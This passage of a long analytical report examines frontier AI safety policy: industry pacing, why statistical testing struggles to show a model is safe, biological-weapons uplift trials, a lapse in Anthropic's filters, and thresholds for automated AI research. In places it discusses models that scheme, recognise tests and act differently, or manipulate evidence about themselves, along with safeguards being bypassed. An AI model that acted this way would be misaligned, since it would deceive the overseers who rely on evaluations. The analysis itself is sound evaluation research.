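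This part of antitrust law applies to agreements, and a company is generally free to slow down on its own. So it may matter that Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each lab could adopt individually, while Altman hopes the whole field will agree to them. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid the antitrust problem.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, doesn't go that far. According to Altman, the companies agreed to establish standards and best practices to make their systems safer. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, which is weaker than requiring them. It evidently didn't set a common limit on capabilities, because Altman was still hoping for one two months later. An accord also can't change antitrust law by itself, though companies may feel safer discussing shared standards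 when the White House has encouraged them to.

### Whether pacing is enough

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan falls far short. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The United States isn't nearly that many years ahead of China, so the two countries would probably have to reach a deal. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

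Davidmanheim would also stop all training until there are agreed rules. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy can be justified only if careful management and moderate caution can make AI safe enough, so Amodei has to believe they can. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

Amodei answers that a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take, and nobody has strong evidence on that. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable, but he also says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Unless China slows down too, the United States could use up its whole lead and still not gain the time he wants.

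It is also unclear when a slowdown would end. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, notes that even if it is safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that. Pachocki's milestone is meant to address this problem, but a better monitor would only support an argument that a model is safe, and developers would still have to judge whether the argument is good enough.

### China and the leading companies

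Other people worry that a slowdown would go too far. Anthropic itself has argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules for its use, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. Anyone who accepts this could reasonably ask why American companies should slow down at all.

Amodei replies that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, and wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is useful, but far short of an agreement to slow down. Export controls and safety cooperation may also conflict, since China has little reason to accept a limit meant to preserve an American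 lead.

A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. He also writes that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a smaller competitor might understandably find suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern that restrictions leave fewer companies in the market also applies.

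Amodei's proposed law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, so a start-up wouldn't have to pay for testing and resident evaluators until it had nearly caught up. The limits might also help it catch up, because if no company may train a model beyond a certain level, the leaders have to wait there while others approach. The start-up would be worse off if the rules took effect well below the frontier, or if the leading companies decided what counted as safe enough to go further.

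## Why danger is usually easier to show than safety

A tester who gets a model to break into a well-protected computer has shown that the model can do it. If the tester tries for a month and the model fails every time, the model may be unable to do it, or the tester may not have drawn out its full ability. So one success of the right kind is enough to show danger, while a developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability has to rule out successes that nobody has produced yet.

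Barnett and Thiergart say that tests set only a lower limit on a model's ability. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a security benchmark. After Google researchers built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71 percent of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The 5 percent figure correctly measured the model with the first set of tools but greatly understated what the model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about a model's capabilities is only "a claim about a testing configuration" unless it includes details of how the testers drew them out.

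### The rule of three

Even a well-designed test that finds no harmful answers only puts a statistical upper bound on how often the model gives them. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of a certain kind of request, and testers try *n* independent requests of that kind. The chance that they see no harmful answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they see none, the usual 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because at a higher rate they would probably have seen at least one. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

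Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has had no complications in 300 operations can say with 95 percent confidence only that the complication rate is below about 1 in 100.

A model that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail 1 time in 1,000, and bounding the failure rate at 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials. The largest of the eight widely used sets of test questions examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) had 2,100 questions. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of getting through all 520 without a failure.

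A failure rate of 1 in a million dangerous queries may still be too high. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that released models answer billions of queries a day. If one query in a thousand is dangerous, a model that answers a billion queries a day will receive a million dangerous ones and fail about once a day.

Jones and colleagues partly address this problem by estimating how likely each test request is to get a harmful answer, even if it hasn't got one yet. This matters because a model that refuses a request 999 times may answer it on the thousandth. They then extrapolate from the ten highest estimates to the highest they would expect in a much larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. This method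 improves on counting failures, but it works only if the test requests are like the ones people will actually send.

### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Software engineers had this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the bugs that remain after the common ones are fixed take too long to appear. For one experimental program, they calculate that the last bug that needed fixing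 would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what someone should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

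After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. In *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, Rushby puts the total operating time of all the aircraft of one type at about a billion hours, and feasible testing at about 100,000. If the software runs without a failure for all 100,000 hours of testing, the formula gives it about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the billion hours without one.

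Aircraft software is nevertheless very reliable, and engineers have good reason to expect that before it flies. They are already confident because they have examined the design, the code and the development process extremely closely, and testing adds a little to that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that this approach requires a near-complete understanding of the critical parts, which they consider infeasible for AI. An AI developer therefore has to rely much more on testing, which can't justify much confidence by itself, even for aircraft software.

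Nobody can wait a million years, but running a language model 3 million times is quite feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept something similar about ordinary software. They say they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, and that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. People can't read 3 million answers from a language model, so another program has to identify the harmful ones. If that program consistently misses one kind of harmful answer, a dangerous model could get a perfect result.

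### Why AI trials count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many versions of one question, and a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions in each family of questions and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 3,000 questions then counts as about 880 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 290. An expert's hundred attempts to get past a model's safeguards count as one trial if the expert adjusts each attempt in light of the last.

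Whole tests can overlap too. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own. Part of the evidence was that the model failed eleven tests of how well it understood its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that nine of the eleven tested essentially the same thing, whether the model could notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The eleven failures were therefore closer to three independent pieces of evidence.

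Test requests may also differ from those a model gets after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark questions were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is limited evidence, because the real queries came from ordinary users and the benchmarks are supposed to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it's hard to say whether the benchmarks imitate them well. Some problems, such as AI agents relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

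Finally, what people can do with a model changes after the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that a model might use newer models as tools, which would give it abilities that its testers never saw. Letting a model work for longer can also raise its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models use much more computation and still describes its results as a conservative lower bound, since more elaborate methods might do better. Relying on any of these results also means assuming that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test as when it doesn't.

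### An unclear result in numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how much a test result should change someone's mind. If 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, the chance that a given model is dangerous is 20 percent before any test. A fairly good test that catches 70 percent of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the 800 safe ones will flag 140 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. A flagged model then has a 78 percent chance of being dangerous (140 out of 180), and an unflagged model has a 7 percent chance (60 out of 820).

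Now suppose the test is too easy, and half of the safe models do well enough to be flagged. It still flags 140 dangerous models, but also 400 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 26 percent chance of being dangerous and an unflagged one has a 13 percent chance. The developer started at 20 percent, so it has learned very little either way. The table adds an even easier test, which nearly every dangerous model passes. All the numbers are invented.

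| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance of danger if flagged | Chance of danger if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |
| Unclear | 70% | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| Very easy | 99% | 50% | 33% | 0.5% |

The unclear test is a small example of Anthropic's zone of ambiguity. It also can't settle a disagreement about whether a model is dangerous. If one person initially thinks there is a 2 percent chance of danger and another thinks 60 percent, they should think 3 percent and 68 percent after the model is flagged. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree about as much as before. If a test flags safe and dangerous models equally often, its result shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

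Even a clean result on the fairly good test may not justify a release. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer should release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. One clean result leaves the odds at about 1 to 13. Three clean results from independent tests of the same quality would lower them to about 1 to 127, which is low enough, but the DeepMind review shows that tests often appear independent when they are not.

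### When danger is the harder thing to show

The very easy test in the table reverses the usual asymmetry. A model that can't pass it is almost certainly safe, but passing is only weak evidence of danger. Righetti (2024) argues in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that real tests for biological weapons are like this. Passing one still proves that the model has an ability, but only the ability to answer questions.

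As models pass the easy tests, companies replace those tests with somewhat harder ones. Righetti warned in 2024 that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Anthropic reported something close to this in February 2026.

Righetti would instead start from a test that people agree in advance would be convincing. It resembles the Carnegie Endowment's ideal evaluation, except that participants would each get $50,000 and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. This comes much closer to the real danger than a list of questions does, but it still needs a threshold, and Righetti isn't sure whether a 5 percent success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50 percent. If the group without AI also did well, the result would be alarming but would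 be little evidence that the model added to the danger.

Danger is easier to show when the test closely resembles the harm. For hacking, testers can have a model attack a realistic copy of a company's network, which takes much the same skills as breaking into a real one. Tests for biological weapons resemble the harm much less, because testers rightly stop well before the dangerous step.

Clean results can also be strong evidence if the failure would be common. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers 1 time in 100 with one that gives them 1 time in 200. The worse model should give about five harmful answers to 520 requests, so seeing none favours the better model by about 14 to 1. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same clean result favours the better model by only about 1.03 to 1. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms and far too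 small for rare ones. This seems right, though people hope that catastrophes will be among the rare harms.

### Can better testing close the gap?

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. Testers who worry about human attackers only have to be better than those attackers at finding what a model can do, even if they don't find the limit of its ability. A developer can test versions without safety training, so it would probably outdo an amateur. But if someone steals or publishes the weights, attackers get much the same access, and a hostile government may have better specialists than the developer. Barnett and Thiergart thought testing in 2024 fell well short of what the exception requires.

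The exception doesn't cover a misaligned model acting by itself, because the model might use abilities that no human tester has drawn out. Further training can help testers find an ability if they have examples of it to train on, but nobody has examples of a kind of attack that no human has invented. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that early-warning tests will always give a warning, because the easier ability and the dangerous one might appear together, for instance if a single improvement in training produced both.

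*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) replies that this concern is valid but manageable, as long as people treat test results as lower limits and keep conservative safety margins. Barnett and Thiergart also want conservative limits, so the two papers largely agree on what to do. But a margin has to be about as wide as the possible error. When better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5 percent to 100, the error covered nearly the whole scale. A developer that allowed for errors of that size everywhere could hardly ever call a model safe.

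A more promising reply is to measure how good the testers are. Kaur recommends that a developer first try its testing method on a model known to have the ability and count how often the method finds it. That would replace the invented 70 percent in the example above with a real number. The developer also needs to know how often the method flags a safe model. Suppose a thorough attack finds the ability in 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of safe ones. If failures occur on only 1 in 1,000 prompts, one attack that finds nothing is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts. Hiring better testers may therefore help more than writing thousands of extra questions.

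This answers part of Barnett and Thiergart's complaint that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. It works best for abilities that some earlier model already has. If the new model is better than the old one at recognising tests, the method will catch it less often than the trial run suggests. For an ability that no model has had, there is no model on which to run the trial. Still, a measured detection rate would be much better than an assurance that the testers tried hard. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none publish the rate.

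## Biological weapons: models that pass the tests without proving the danger

Developers found early on that their models were passing the biology tests, but nobody could say how much danger this implied. The threshold concerns whether a model could help someone with modest training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological weapon. That person would need knowledge, much of which a model can clearly supply, and practical skills, which people usually learn by working beside someone who already has them. It is much less clear that a chatbot can teach a beginner skills such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

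### From exam questions to the laboratory

The easiest evidence to collect comes from written questions. According to METR (2026), in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But experts write these questions in technical language, so a high score mostly shows that a model can help someone who already knows what to ask.

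Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which biologists question a model at length and judge whether its advice would help an attacker. The biologists can follow up on a suspicious answer, and they may notice that a plan the model presents confidently would fail. But their verdict is an opinion, and another group might reach a different one.

Uplift trials are easiest to run when the participants work entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. On a virology test, the average score was 28 percent with the models and 5 percent without them. Across all the tests, the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's headline figure is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

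In a planning trial, participants write out how they would obtain a weapon, and experts grade the plans. This is closer to what an attacker would do, but a person can write a good plan and still be unable to carry it out. Only a laboratory trial tests whether they can, and until 2026 the public laboratory trials were short or had ten or fewer participants.

### Three precautionary decisions in 2025

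On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model was past the threshold, as it had with every earlier model, but it had not concluded that the model was past it.

Part of the evidence was a planning trial described in the technical report Anthropic published with the model. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of five times would add significant risk and that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. The result was below the 2.8 limit, but each group had only about ten people, so the true uplift could easily have been above it.

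OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated the system as "High" capability in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for the company's weapons threshold, and also added safeguards as a precaution.

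Three competitors accepted extra restrictions within about ten weeks, though none had proof that its model was dangerous. This is probably the best example so far of the precautionary rule working across the industry.

### The laboratory trial

In February 2026, Anthropic called the results of a laboratory trial ambiguous without naming the trial. It almost certainly meant the one reported six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund the study. Luca Righetti, who had called in 2024 for harder and more convincing tests, was one of its two senior authors.

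The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use language models. These were models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and the Gemini 2.5 series, with the safety classifiers switched off.

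Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table gives the results for this measure and for cell culture, where the AI models seemed to help most. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added a statistical model that combines the results of all five tasks, and the table includes two estimates from it. A ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better.

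| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| All three core tasks, combined estimate | | | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
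| A typical task of this kind, combined estimate | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse, but only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. The interval for AI's effect runs from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times, so we can conclude very little from the main result alone.

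The other measures suggest a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. People with AI also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, calls this "a positive trend". That seems fair, as long as it isn't taken as a firm finding.

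An average uplift of 1.42 per task could compound, because an attacker would have to complete many tasks. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, success at all five would be nearly six times as likely. The trial gives little evidence of such compounding, because the estimated uplift for the three core tasks together is no higher than for a typical single task.

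### Why good scores didn't become good laboratory work

The same kind of model that outscored virologists helped beginners only modestly, if at all. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. The models gave clear step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes in the DNA task, and people using them asked for the right materials no more often than people without them. An expert would probably have noticed some of those mistakes.

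Novices may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model find the problem. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have been enough. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

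The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The forecasters they surveyed were more cautious but still expected 12 and 27 percent. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In some ways the trial was easier than making a weapon. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain restricted materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined group could keep going for years.

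The researchers also had trouble keeping up with new models. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks of the trial left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case for the most advanced models, and this warning matters even more now that several stronger generations have appeared since the trial.

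### How Anthropic rated the risk in August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, the company acts as though its models have crossed the threshold and rates the remaining risk as low, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also rates the remaining risk for novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

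The threshold for novel weapons concerns a very different attacker from the undergraduate. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, trying to make a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model would have to replace specialists of whom there might be only a few hundred in the world.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic now says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but can't replace the specialists. Before the May revision, the threshold covered significant help, so the company would have found it hard to say that its models were below it. The new wording may well describe the real bottleneck better, but a developer can hardly expect outsiders to be reassured when it narrows a threshold just as its models approach it.

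*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the estimates behind the rating for novel weapons. Anthropic thinks the chance that a given group tries to make such a weapon and the chance that an attempt succeeds are each 1 to 10 percent. If an attempt succeeds, Anthropic puts the chance that someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

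The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so "low" covers very different levels of risk. Mowshowitz accepts the rating for now but thinks some of the estimates are too low, especially the chance that a finished weapon gets used or escapes. He also questions the argument that a model with poor strategic judgement won't be much help in a single conversation, since a capable team might need only one missing piece of knowledge, and the model might have it.

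These judgements rely increasingly on people because the automated tests are no longer informative. MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's case rests mostly on red-teaming, in which the model failed to show expert-level ideas, sound strategy or well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test for novel weapons that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. So the evidence for the higher threshold now comes mainly from expert opinion, much as it did for the lower one before anyone ran laboratory trials.

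### Eleven months without the filters

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that its safeguards had been less complete than it thought. From May 2025, when it introduced the stricter protections, until April 2026, the filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms contractors use to rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even an attacker with basic skills.

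A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the records of suspicious conversations, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

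Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse increased the real-world risk. The search supports this, but it relied on one model to recognise dangerous conversations. In a separate incident affecting the same platforms, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to some of its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, again without the biological filters.

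In its February report, Anthropic rated the biological risk as very low without considering these platforms. It has since raised the rating to low, and it says the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely. That seems right. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability has to rely on its safeguards, and Anthropic was wrong about where its safeguards were working for most of the first year they were in place.

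### Did the precaution work?

The case for the precautionary decisions is that they imposed a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic says that the burden of the safeguards was manageable, and its two main competitors took similar steps. If models raise a novice's chance of success by 40 percent, or even by much less, filtering a small share of conversations is probably worth it. Nobody has linked a biological attack to these models, but that is only weak evidence that the filters work, because such attacks were very rare before the models existed.

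There is some evidence that people try to use AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Anthropic disrupted this activity between December 2025 and August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). This doesn't show that anyone was close to a weapon, or that Claude would have made the difference. But these users were scientists, and most public evidence on uplift concerns beginners.

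The case against is that the evidence was too weak to convince anyone who wasn't already inclined to act. Sceptics can point out that the largest trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. Others can reply, just as accurately, that the trial was too small, that most of its other results favoured the AI group, and that the models are now much better. A legislature seems unlikely to impose expensive restrictions on that basis.

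Both readings seem right, because they concern different decisions. The evidence was good enough to justify filters, which a company can afford and later remove, but not to justify stopping development. The filters also hinder biologists with legitimate questions, which makes them harder to defend the longer the evidence stays unclear.

### What study would settle it

A convincing trial would need more people. Suppose 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, as in the internet group. A conventional analysis would require about 640 people, 320 in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is roughly four times as many as Active Site recruited. Giving participants longer than eight weeks might raise the success rates and reduce the number needed. Counting completed steps would also help, if the researchers chose this measure in advance.

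The trial should include trained biologists as well as novices. Biologists are more likely to notice a model's mistakes, so the model may help them more, and the threshold for novel weapons isn't about novices. The biologists could work on a harmless project that requires similar judgement, with and without the model.

The delay is harder to deal with. Medical researchers sometimes use platform trials, which keep a control group running and add new treatments as they become available. A standing laboratory could test new models this way and give developers results every few months. Old evidence of danger can still be useful, because if a 2025 model clearly helped novices succeed, a stronger model with the same access would presumably help them at least as much. A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date much faster, because it can't show that the next model is safe.

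Finally, developers, governments and some of the sceptics would have to agree before the trial on how to respond to each possible result. They might decide, for example, that filters become mandatory if novices' success rate doubles, and that companies must withhold the model until they can secure it if half of the novices succeed. Without such an agreement, a larger trial would measure the uplift more precisely, but people could still disagree about whether it was large enough to matter.

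## Automated AI research: a threshold that may already have been crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, so it should be easier to apply than the vaguely worded thresholds for biological weapons. In February 2026 the company judged the risk from automated research to be very low. By November it had told prospective investors that it might soon reach the threshold, and some outsiders thought it had already reached it.

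### Why faster research counts as a danger

Anthropic counts a model that speeds up AI research as a danger because faster progress could make all the other threats in its policy, such as new weapons and sabotage by misaligned models, develop very quickly. The speedup itself doesn't hurt anyone, but it would give governments and safety researchers less time to respond to each threat. For instance, about six months passed between the end of Active Site's laboratory trial and the publication of its results. If the pace of progress doubled, models would improve as much in six months as they used to in a year.

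The threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where a sudden lead could upset the balance of power between countries. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. The policy warns that models that can do most of the research may also be doing much of the risk assessment. People would then have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence about themselves.

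The filters that companies use against biological misuse are little help here, because the developer's own staff use the model to speed up AI research, as the company intended. A developer can reduce this danger by restricting its own use of the model, as in the waiting periods that Amodei proposed, but this slows its main business. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold.

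### How the wording changed

Anthropic has reworded the threshold several times since March 2025.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (2.1) | Two thresholds: fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective computing power |
| February 2026 (3.0) | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
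| April 2026 (3.1) | The same doubling, with a clarification that it means the progress of AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 (3.4) | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation |

Anthropic made the April change because readers had pointed out that the February wording could be read in two ways, and it said the substance was not significantly different. The original sentence fits the company's reading better. But the two readings differ greatly, because researchers who get twice as much done still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

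If the threshold had been about productivity, Anthropic might have crossed it that spring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years earlier, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

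The July version uses an example to show what doubling the rate of progress means. If the computing power used for training triples in a normal year, and better algorithms make it three times as effective, effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, so effective computing power grows 81-fold, not 18-fold.

By July Anthropic had also changed the baseline from progress between 2018 and 2024 to the fastest progress over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Progress must be double both that rate and the rate the company would otherwise expect. The fastest stretch is at least as fast as an average one, so the change probably makes the threshold harder to reach. But Anthropic only has to *expect* the doubling, and it doesn't have to prove that automation is the cause.

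The July version took effect on July 8, a week before the date Anthropic used for assessing its models in its August risk report. A company has good reason to improve its definition as it learns more about what it is measuring. But outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a convenient adjustment when the company makes the change so close to the threshold.

### The staff survey

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Its evidence included a small survey of staff about their use of the model. Staff are sensible people to ask because they know both the work and the model, but the reliability of their answers depends on the quality of the survey.

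METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several problems with the survey. It had too few participants, and its questions were poorly framed and didn't allow sufficiently precise answers. METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to answer questions like these accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results, which matters much more in a small survey than in a large one.

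METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. This was probably the most important criticism, because by November the whole dispute was about acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. From the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. This is decent evidence, but much of it became available only after the release and so could not have justified Anthropic's judgement at the time.

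A controlled experiment would be more convincing than a survey, and METR had already tried one. In the first half of 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. It began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so the experiment likely underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't accurately measure how long tasks took developers who ran several AI agents at once.

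Active Site could ask half the novices in its experiment to work with only the internet. But a similar experiment on AI research gets harder to run as AI tools improve, because fewer good researchers will agree to work without them.

### Tests that no longer set a ceiling

Capability tests can rule out automated AI research only while testers have tasks that the model can't do, although the tests were meant to be more conclusive than staff opinion.

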